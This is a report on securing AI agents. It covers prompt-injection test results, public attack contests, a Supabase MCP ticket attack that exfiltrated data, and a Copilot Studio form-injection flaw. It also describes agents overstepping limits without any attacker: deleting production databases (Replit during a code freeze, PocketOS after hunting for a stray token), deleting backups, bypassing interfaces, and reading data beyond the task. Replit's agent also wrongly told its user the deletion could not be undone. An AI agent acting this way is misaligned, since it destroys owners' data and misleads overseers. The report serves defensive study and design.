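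Research on image classifiers had already shown that defences can fail against attacks adapted to them. Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past 13 defences against images altered to fool a model, even though the designers of those defences had tried to test them with adapted attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers and found that researchers still mostly test defences against fixed, hand-written templates, although 14 of the 37 attack papers use automated search.

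Their review also found that some defences score well by making the agent ignore what it reads. This works on benchmarks where the user's prompt fully specifies the task, but fails when the agent has to act on something in a file. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

Nasr and colleagues allow that better training could help. They report that training image models on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection, while training them against attacks optimised during training gave meaningful robustness. OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker, so the failure of the 12 defences doesn't settle how well its newest models would resist attacks.

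### The same model in different settings

A model that resists planted instructions in one kind of work can be vulnerable to them in another. The table gives Anthropic's July 2026 results for three of its models, all with extended thinking. Each cell shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. The added safeguards in the last column are classifiers that check tool results for planted instructions and, in the browser test, a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

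| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Mythos 5 appeared slightly safer than Opus 5 in the coding results, but attacks on it in the browser succeeded eight times as often. The contrast was even sharper for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a screen with extended thinking, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

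Extended thinking doesn't have a consistent effect either. For Opus 4.8, it cut the coding rate from 17.44% to 7.03% of attempts but raised the browser rate from 17.8% to 31.5%. An owner should therefore look for a figure that matches both the agent's work and its configuration.

The attackers in these tests also differed. For coding, Anthropic tested the new models with attacks that Gray Swan's automated attacker had refined against earlier ones. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. In the computer-use test, the attacker optimised directly against the test cases. In the browser test, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses.

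The zero in the browser row is impressive, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the true rate is zero. Even if they were a random sample of the situations browser agents face, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The red-teamers also had only ten attempts at each scenario.

### What happens when the public attacks

Public contests let many people look for weaknesses that a developer's own testers might miss. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan's ART contest drew thousands of attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on its successor, which Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios.

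They succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%), including at least one against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust. Some general attack patterns worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, so an attacker wouldn't always need to know which model an agent used.

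In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted instruction makes it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant had mentioned doing this, the attack would have failed under the contest's rules. The reported success rates are therefore lower than the rate at which agents took the harmful action.

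In other ways the contest was easier than a real attack. Contestants saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. Most models also ran with thinking disabled. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not a measure of how often real attacks happen. Because the rules required attacks to be hidden, that bound can apply only to concealed attacks.

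The number of successful attacks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. The contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

In a smaller challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his OpenClaw assistant and try to make it leak a secret. By contrast, nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts, according to Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with explicit rules in its prompt against revealing credentials, running commands or changing its own files because of an email.

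This is good evidence that a strong model with clear rules can withstand many amateur attacks. But the test covered only one set-up and one goal, and it may have been one of the hard scenarios in which few attacks succeed. The attackers wanted to extract something the prompt had specifically told the model to protect. An instruction that looked like ordinary office work might have succeeded more often.

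### Why the published figures can't be ranked

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own test, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate per attempt fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so a new attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red doesn't.

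The 0.21% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.56% for Opus 5 in coding, because the two companies used different attackers and scenarios. The difference between the figures may reflect the tests as much as the models.

Gray Swan's newer benchmark, IPI (indirect prompt injection), comes closer to a common test. Its 1,130 attacks, spread across 28 scenarios, were chosen because they worked on several models. In Anthropic's July card, attackers given one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the lowest rate for a model from outside Anthropic.

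Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards, so any bias should favour the competitors. However, the attacks are fixed, and none was adapted to Opus 5. The benchmark measures resistance to good known attacks, the kind of test that the 12 defences had passed before Nasr and colleagues attacked them.

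The ranking of the three versions of GPT-5.6 depends on the test. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's indirect test gave average attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the most robust. The order reverses on the IPI benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. This may be partly because one test counts single attempts and the other counts groups of 15, but a buyer who trusted either ranking could choose the wrong model for their purpose.

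One company's figures may not be comparable over time either. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, while the July test gave 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8. Anthropic used stronger attacks in the July test and selected only environments where the model was certain to see the planted text, so the higher rate doesn't show that the newer model was weaker.

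Some developers have published much less than Anthropic about how often their models obey planted instructions. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026. It found that Anthropic reported results for four settings, OpenAI reported one score for one setting, and Google reported no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Owners can't assume that a model without a published figure rarely obeys planted instructions.

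### Whether a low rate is low enough

Some people at AI developers and in the press now think the problem is nearly solved in practice. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that a well-trained model with two layers of classifiers reduces the attack success rate to "~0". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws a similar conclusion from the 129 browser scenarios. If they are right, agents could safely work with fewer interruptions and access more systems.

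Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of attacks that succeeded without any safeguards in place fell by a factor of about 8 to 13 in all three settings. One layer of classifiers checks incoming text and another checks outgoing actions, so an attacker has to get past both.

But Anthropic wrote in its system card for Opus 4.5 that its figures showed progress and did not mean the problem was solved. In December 2025, OpenAI stated that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues). David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also thinks there may never be a complete fix. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers prevention impossible in the general case but says developers are getting much better at blocking attacks in specific cases.

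Willison objects to relying on training at all. He read the Opus 4.5 chart as showing that one attempt in twenty still works, and wants developers to assume, when they design applications, that a motivated attacker will get through. Narisetty and colleagues argue that if a defence's chance of failure keeps growing as attacks are repeated, the defence reduces the number of incidents but sets no limit on them. The ART results suggest that this chance may level off in some scenarios, which weakens the argument a little, but it still holds for anyone who can't tell whether their deployment is one of those.

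The disagreement is partly about whether an attack's success rate can be treated like a hardware failure rate. An engineer can plan for a disk that fails 0.2% of the time, but an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it until the developer notices. Against that wording, the model's failure rate may be many times the published average. Withholding a permission limits what the agent can do regardless of the wording.

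An agent's risk depends on the number of attacks it meets as well as the average success rate, and tests of models can't measure that number. Suppose an assistant reads 50 hostile emails a month and each has an independent 0.2% chance of working. The chance of at least one success is about 10% in a month and 70% in a year. That may be acceptable if the worst result is a misleading summary that the owner will check anyway, but using the assistant would be reckless if it could send out the firm's customer records.

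## Damage done by over-privileged agents with no attacker

A model that ignored every planted instruction could still wreck the system it runs on while trying to do what its owner asked. Prompt injection tests don't measure this risk, and Meta's Rule of Two doesn't cover mistakes. But the damage from an accident depends on the same permissions as the damage from an attack, so restricting them helps against both.

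An invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription can make a mistake that passes every technical check. OpenAI contrasts the agent with an employee, who would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone else, and with conventional software, which would stop because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent may go ahead, and the payment system would let the payment through because it checks the recipient and the amount, but not whether anyone wanted the renewal.

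OpenAI's remedy is to give the agent authority only for its current task and to require independent approval for any new commitment. Routine invoices still go through without interruption.

### How an agent goes beyond its task

Sometimes the agent misjudges how much the request covers. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a casually worded request to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old backup that held the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the backup.

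Requests to clean up seem especially risky. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a search for harmless-looking requests that lead an agent to do damage. Of the 437 that did so with Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 asked for a clean, tidy or minimal result, and the agent treated source files and backups as clutter. Other requests led it to loosen file permissions too much or to set up background jobs that kept running after the task ended.

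An agent may also treat access to a tool as permission to use it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts sensitive code in a reply from the user's account.

Agents can also expose credentials without an attacker. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to move a database to a new format. Each agent opened a configuration file, found the production credentials and copied them into the migration script. The script could have referred to the credentials by name, which would have hidden the password from anyone who later read it.

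Agents also look for ways around obstacles. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on long tasks that they carried out through a computer's screen. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were given 108 tasks each, and they bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. Such shortcuts may do no damage, but bypassing the interface also skips any warnings and confirmation steps in it.

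### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. Replit hosted both the app and its database of business contacts, and the agent could change the live data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a code freeze.

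The agent deleted the live database anyway. Lemkin wrote on X that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze and shutdown and deletes our entire database" (SFist, 2025). According to an incident report that *SNARE* cites, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The agent told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. But The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Replit recovered the data, according to a press article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. There was little public dispute about fault, since Replit's chief executive apologised, as Tom's Hardware reported. Lemkin's instructions were clear, but no technical barrier separated the agent from the live data.

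### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to monitor their costs failed in one region. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption lasted 13 hours (Reuters, via WIXX).

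Amazon says the interruption was brief and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports Amazon's explanation that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon says that compute, storage and database services were unaffected and that no customer contacted it about the failure. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. It denies the newspaper's report of a second AI-related outage.

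Amazon didn't say in its statement what the engineers had told Kiro to do, or whether Kiro deleted the environment. The two explanations are compatible. A misconfigured role would explain why Kiro was able to delete a production environment, and Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have done so too. It doesn't explain why Kiro would delete it. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the misconfigured role.

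### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use for reservations and customer records. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

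The agent looked for an access token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He didn't know it could also delete production data, and says he would never have stored it there if he had. Like the licence Tymshare gave its compiler, the token carried far more authority than its purpose required.

Written rules didn't prevent the deletion. Cursor's prompt and the project's own configuration both contained safety rules. One rule, as Crane quotes it, prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks code changes, so the rule didn't literally cover storage volumes. He concludes that such rules are advisory and that enforcement has to be in the systems the agent calls.

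Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume, so they disappeared with the data. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the database, and the customer has all its data back, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Abdelwahab says the API call (a request from one program to another) had made the backups look unavailable.

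Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, and says every Railway token has nearly unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest scope available, though he concedes that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious. They agree that the token could do more than the work required. It is less clear whether a careful customer should have noticed, but Railway's protections had an obvious gap. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while deletions through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

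Both the Replit and the Cursor agent wrote confessions when their users asked what had happened. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Replit's agent as calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", and the Cursor agent listed the rules it had broken. These confessions are weak evidence of what caused the deletions, because a model generates its explanation afterwards, from a prompt that already contains the failure and the user's complaint. Replit's agent was even wrong about whether the data was recoverable. The record of each agent's tool calls and permissions is better evidence.

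### How often agents overreach without an attacker

Researchers have tried to measure overreach by giving agents ordinary tasks that offer a tempting way to exceed their instructions. Zhang and colleagues built 286 such tasks from 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. In every task, the agent could take the unauthorised action but didn't need to take it to finish.

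Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.1% at high and 19.3% at low).

Some of these runs included planted instructions, but on matched tasks agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious ones (17.6%). This may be because developers have trained models more to recognise attacks and harmful outcomes than to respect the limits of a request. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. Consulting the user may not have caused the difference, because Zhang and colleagues didn't randomly assign agents to ask, and cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less.

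*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. The researchers wrote 648 tasks, each with a permitted route to the goal and a convenient unauthorised shortcut, and tested 13 models on them. In one task, the agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs, but some agents also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

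The most capable models crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% of its tasks but crossed a boundary in 57.1% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick did so in only 2.9%, largely because it completed just 26.9% of its tasks. Buyers therefore need the completion rate to interpret a low rate of overreach.

These figures don't show how often agents overreach in everyday work, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took an unauthorised shortcut. They also placed hints in tool results that gave no orders but made the shortcut look like a natural next step. A human check of 20 tasks found that only 70% had a feasible permitted route. In the larger set the researchers analysed, 86% of tasks had at least one run that succeeded without overstepping, so overreach was usually avoidable.

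Most of the violations involved reading too much data rather than destroying anything. *OverAct* (2026) also found that excess tool calls mostly retrieve more information on the subject of the request. It distinguishes between what the user literally asked for, what the user would want, and what is safe in that deployment. A user may be pleased that an agent looked up an extra document, even if a benchmark counts that as a violation, but deleting the wrong database is a mistake by any of these standards.

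For coding agents, the choice of harness seems to matter more than the choice of model. Yubin Qu's team measured this in two benchmarks, but a different harness was safest in each. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond its task in each harness.

| Harness | First benchmark: 500 fixed scenarios | Second benchmark: adaptive scenarios, stricter scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
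| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

Qu and colleagues attributed OpenHands' low rate in the first benchmark to its asking before it continues, but in the second it had by far the highest rate. The second benchmark's scoring also counts any unrequested addition or deletion of a file, including some that a user would have accepted. Its tests concentrated on scenarios that had already produced overreach, and altered the requests to add pressure. Across 10,000 runs, 19.51% counted as overreach, which *SNARE* describes as a measure of how often its method can provoke the behaviour, not how often it occurs naturally. Neither ranking is enough on its own for an owner to choose a harness.

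The first benchmark also tested whether stating the limits of a task helps. On 76 pairs of scenarios in Claude Code, three models overstepped in 0% to 3.9% of runs when the prompt stated what the user had authorised, and in 15.8% to 21.1% when it did not. In more varied scenarios, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points for the one model that Qu and colleagues examined. A clear scope is worth writing down because it takes almost no effort, but an agent can ignore it, as happened with Lemkin's freeze.

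### Controls that work against attacks and mistakes

| Control | Against an attacker | Against the agent's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering untrusted content | Stops some planted instructions | Does nothing, since there is no hostile text to find |
| Stating the limits of the task | Weak, because attackers can look for wording that gets past it | Prevents some mistakes |
| Separate production credentials | A hijacked test session can't reach live data | A mistaken deletion affects only test data |
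| Reversible operations | The owner can undo damage if the attacker can't make it permanent | The owner can undo damage if someone notices in time |
| Backups the agent can't delete | Limit destruction but don't prevent theft | Limit the loss to changes since the last copy |
| Spending limits | Cap what a thief can take | Cap the cost of an unwanted purchase |

Filters examine what the agent reads, so they don't help when the owner's request leads to the damage. A classifier that screens the agent's actions can catch some mistakes, but the last four controls in the table don't depend on a person or machine judging the agent's intentions correctly.

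Separate credentials for staging and production would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The agent was working in staging, and a staging-only token would have failed on production. But separate credentials don't help if the production token is also on the machine, because a stuck agent may search for it.

#### Making actions reversible

Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. The owner can restore the data during this period. Agents usually call an API rather than click through a dashboard, so a delay or confirmation step that exists only in the dashboard won't protect against them. The service has to apply the delay to every deletion request.

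The delay must also be long enough for someone to notice the problem. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay may end before anyone opens the archive on Monday. The agent shouldn't be able to shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted items, because an attacker would do that next, and an agent trying to free up space might too.

Some actions can't be reversed. Nobody can recall an email once a stranger has read it, and if an agent copies a password into a shared file, the owner has to replace the password. OpenAI advises companies to define an enforced limit, a required approval and a recovery path for each consequential type of action. If there is no recovery path, the company has to rely on the limit and the approval to prevent damage.

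#### Protecting the backups

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't reach credentials that control it. Crane complains that Railway's ordinary backups were in "the same blast radius as the original". Storing them on a different disk would not be enough if the same token could erase both the backups and the original. The safest arrangement is a separate account that accepts new copies but doesn't let the agent's account alter or delete old ones.

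More frequent backups reduce how much work a deletion destroys. With nightly backups, PocketOS would have lost at most a day's bookings, but the copy Crane first restored was missing three months of them. Restoring a backup occasionally is also a useful test. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether the data was recoverable, though it turned out to be. Lemkin's case suggests that the owner should learn the recovery procedure beforehand, rather than ask the agent that caused the damage.

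#### Limiting spending

A limit on each payment isn't enough if the agent can make many payments. If an agent with a $500 limit per payment gets stuck in a loop, it could spend $50,000 in a hundred payments. A daily limit on total spending prevents this, whether the loop comes from a bug or from an attacker who splits a large theft into small amounts. The payment system has to enforce the daily limit, because the agent may lose count or start a new session.

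Spending limits don't stop small but unwanted purchases. The renewal in OpenAI's example could be within both the payment limit and the daily total and still bind the company for years. To prevent this, the payment system would have to treat agreeing to a new contract differently from paying an invoice, and require separate approval however little the contract costs.

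## Limiting credentials and isolating the runtime

The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database would have failed if the token it found had given access only to web domains. It would also have failed if its runtime (its running process and the machine or container around it) had blocked it from reading the file that held the token or connecting to the company that hosted the data.

### Whose login the agent uses

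The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it use its user's login. It can then do whatever the user can, which is usually far more than the task needs. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, can search a user's mail, calendar and company files. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that because Copilot works with the user's permissions, a successful attack could expose anything the user is allowed to see. If the agent reuses the user's session, the logs also record its actions under the user's name, so an investigator can't easily tell the agent's actions from the user's.

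A company can instead create a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and have the agent use it for every employee. The account needs enough access for the most senior person the agent serves, so a junior employee may get more through the agent than by logging in directly. If the account can read salaries, an intern may learn a manager's salary by asking the agent, and the payroll system will treat the request as authorized. An attacker who plants text in the intern's inbox could use the agent to reach payroll the same way.

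The third arrangement gives the agent its own identity and has it act on behalf of a particular user. Each request identifies both of them. If $U$ is the set of actions the user may take, $A$ the set the company allows the agent, and $T$ the set the current task needs, then the service should allow only

$$U \cap A \cap T.$$

Suppose a finance manager can read and pay every invoice, and the company lets its invoice agent read invoices and prepare payments. If she asks for a summary of the March invoices, the agent should only be able to read those invoices. It shouldn't be able to pay them, even though she can, or prepare payments until she gives it a task that requires it.

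| | The user's login | A shared service account | Its own identity, acting for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a hijacked agent can reach | Everything the user can | Everything the agent might need for any of its users | Only what the user, the company and the task all permit |
| What the logs show | The user | The account | The agent, the user and the task |
| How to cut off access | End the user's sessions, which interrupts the user too | Disable the account, which stops the agent for everyone | Revoke one task's or one agent's authority |

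OpenAI recommends that companies keep agents' identities separate from those of their staff. Its guide describes an agent's identity as a combination of records covering the agent's software, the runtime doing the work, the task, and often the client and session. One obstacle is that common login standards were designed for more predictable programs. An agent acting for someone involves at least two principals. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, notes that the standards assume a single authenticated principal, either a person or a fixed machine identity.

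### From a task to a short-lived credential

OpenAI's guide gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but it may not deploy code to production.

1. The developer signs in through the company's usual login. The runtime proves its own identity separately.
2. A company service creates a task token, which records who asked, which runtime will do the work, and what the task permits.
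3. The agent needs to read the code, so the harness presents the task token to a credential service. The service compares the request with the task and issues a credential that can only read this repository and expires after, say, 15 minutes.
4. The harness attaches the credential to its request and sends it. The model receives the code but never the credential.
5. The repository host checks that the credential is genuine, hasn't expired, was meant for this repository and covers the requested action. It also applies its own rules, such as requiring a review before anyone merges a change.
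6. To open the draft pull request, the harness goes back to the credential service for a different credential. A request for permission to merge would fail, because the task doesn't include merging.

In the guide's example, the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved dependency (outside code the project would rely on) and disable a security test. The model may follow them, but dependency and repository policies should block the unsafe changes, and the agent has no authority to merge its proposed changes. It can still waste the developer's time or put something harmful in the draft.

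Because step 4 keeps the credential out of the model's context window, a planted instruction can't make the model reveal it, and the model can't copy it into a script by mistake. The agent can still misuse the credential, because the harness will attach it to whatever request the model generates. The narrow scope from step 3 limits that misuse.

The check at the resource in step 5 matters even after the check in step 3, because an agent can obtain a credential without using the credential service. It might find an old one on the disk, as happened at PocketOS. Only the repository host receives every request, whichever credential comes with it. OpenAI therefore advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

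Shortening a credential's lifetime protects mainly against delayed misuse. A stolen credential that lasts 15 minutes is useful for at most 1/8,640 as long as a key that lasts 90 days, which matters a great deal if the thief sells it or comes back next week. The shorter lifetime helps much less when the misuse is immediate, as in the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. An owner who has to choose should narrow a credential's scope before shortening its lifetime.

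Someone also has to decide what each task permits. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. OpenAI's answer is for the agent to pause when a legitimate task outgrows its scope and ask for a new grant, instead of quietly widening the old one. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this works poorly for recurring tasks. If an agent updates a calendar from the inbox every day, its user won't want to renew the permission each time. A standing grant that covers one calendar and doesn't let the agent invite outsiders would be a reasonable compromise.

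### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

Stopping an agent doesn't invalidate the tokens it has passed on, because many services can verify a signed token without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If an agent passes another service a token valid for 15 minutes, and someone stops the agent two minutes later, the token could keep working for another 13 minutes. A long-lived key would keep working until someone found and deleted it.

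Revoking an agent's credential without stopping the agent may not halt work it has already started. A mail service that has accepted a batch of 5,000 messages may keep sending them. The agent may also have handed part of the job to another agent with its own credential.

According to OpenAI's guide, suspending an agent should stop the issue of new credentials, end its tasks and sessions, and pass the revocation on to the services that accepted its credentials. Responders then have to check that the old credentials have stopped working, a step that Cline missed when it deleted the wrong npm token. The guide also recommends revoking the narrowest affected authority so that useful work can continue. Companies can do this only if the agent had separate credentials for separate tasks. If there is one shared account, they have to either leave the attacker's access in place or cut everyone off.

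### The confused deputy in MCP connections

When an agent uses a tool from an MCP server, the server often has to make a request to an outside service. Booth and colleagues explain that MCP relies mainly on OAuth to authorise agents. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account by giving it a token instead of the password.

This creates a second deputy, because the server also holds authority and acts for others. Suppose a company runs one MCP server for its customer database, and the server logs in with its own key, which gives access to every customer's record. An employee who is allowed to see only her own customers asks for someone else's. The database checks the server's key and returns the record. Like the operating system in Hardy's story, it cannot detect that the person behind the request lacks permission.

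The server can avoid this by obtaining a database token that identifies the employee, so that the database can apply her access limits. The server also has to reject any token issued for a different service. Otherwise, a program that she had allowed to access only her calendar could present its calendar token to the server and get customer records.

Even a perfect chain of tokens doesn't solve the original confused deputy problem, because the agent may be acting on text that a stranger wrote. In SC Media, Nik Kale praises recent frameworks from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group he belongs to, for solving the identity problem well. One of them uses "on-behalf-of" tokens, which record who delegated what to whom. But that record doesn't show whether the user asked for the action, and in Kale's example of the PDF with hidden instructions, the delegation is intact throughout.

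Narrow credentials keep the consequences small, but they can't fill that gap alone. Policies on individual tool calls can help by comparing an action with the request that led to it.

### A support ticket and a key to the whole database

Supabase hosts databases for app developers, many of whom now build with coding agents. In the summer of 2025, researchers at General Analysis published a demonstration of an attack on Supabase's MCP server. In their scenario, a company keeps customers' support tickets in the same database as its private data, and one of its developers asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest tickets.

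Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a security vendor's commentary, describes three levels of access in this set-up. A customer could only create a ticket and add messages to it. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to the sensitive tables. The developer's agent connected with a key called `service_role`, which let it run any query on any table.

The attacker was the customer, whose message in the ticket told the agent to collect private data and write it back into the ticket, where the customer could read it. Willison (2025) observes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that one MCP server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The data could leave through the database itself, without email or a strange web address, because the attacker could read one of the places where the agent could write.

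Supabase's own account, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), says that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It also disputes the idea that MCP bypasses row-level security, the database rules that determine which rows each account may see. Willison writes that the `service_role` key does bypass those rules. The two statements are compatible because the database was enforcing its rules correctly, but the rules exempt that key, which leaves the owner's data exposed either way.

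Supabase had tried to make the model resist commands contained in query results. It wrapped the results in warnings not to follow such commands, checked that weaker models didn't fall for the attack, and experimented with classifiers. The company said these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

Supabase also offers three limits that don't depend on the model: a read-only mode, a mode that confines queries to one project, and a choice of which groups of tools the agent gets. Read-only mode would have stopped this attack, because the agent couldn't have written to the ticket. But the agent could still have read the private tables, and Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode. An agent that also has a browser or an email tool could use it to send the data out.

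If the agent had used a key limited to the support worker's role, it could have listed the tickets without being able to read the sensitive tables. The attacker might still have got it to copy other customers' tickets into the thread, since that role can read tickets and reply to them. A read-only version of the role would have prevented that too, and it would have been enough for the task, since the developer had only asked for a list.

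Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, and to use a development copy or anonymised data instead. But it concedes that many of its customers build alone with AI tools, have no security team, and work directly on the live database because it's the only one they have. At the time, Supabase was planning access tokens with limits on tools and data, which would help customers who don't follow the advice.

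### CVE-2026-21520

Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 22 January, is the official record of the flaw in Copilot Studio, the company's platform for building agents. It rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and classes it as a form of command injection that could let an attacker view sensitive information over the network without logging in. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment in which it listed no exploitation but judged the attack easy to automate.

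CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes a flaw, using details from Capsule Security, which found it. An agent built with Copilot Studio read submissions from a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and lists. The system joined the submitted text to its own instructions, so text in a comment field could redirect the agent. The agent then read customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected lists and emailed them to the attacker. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious but did not stop the agent from sending the data.

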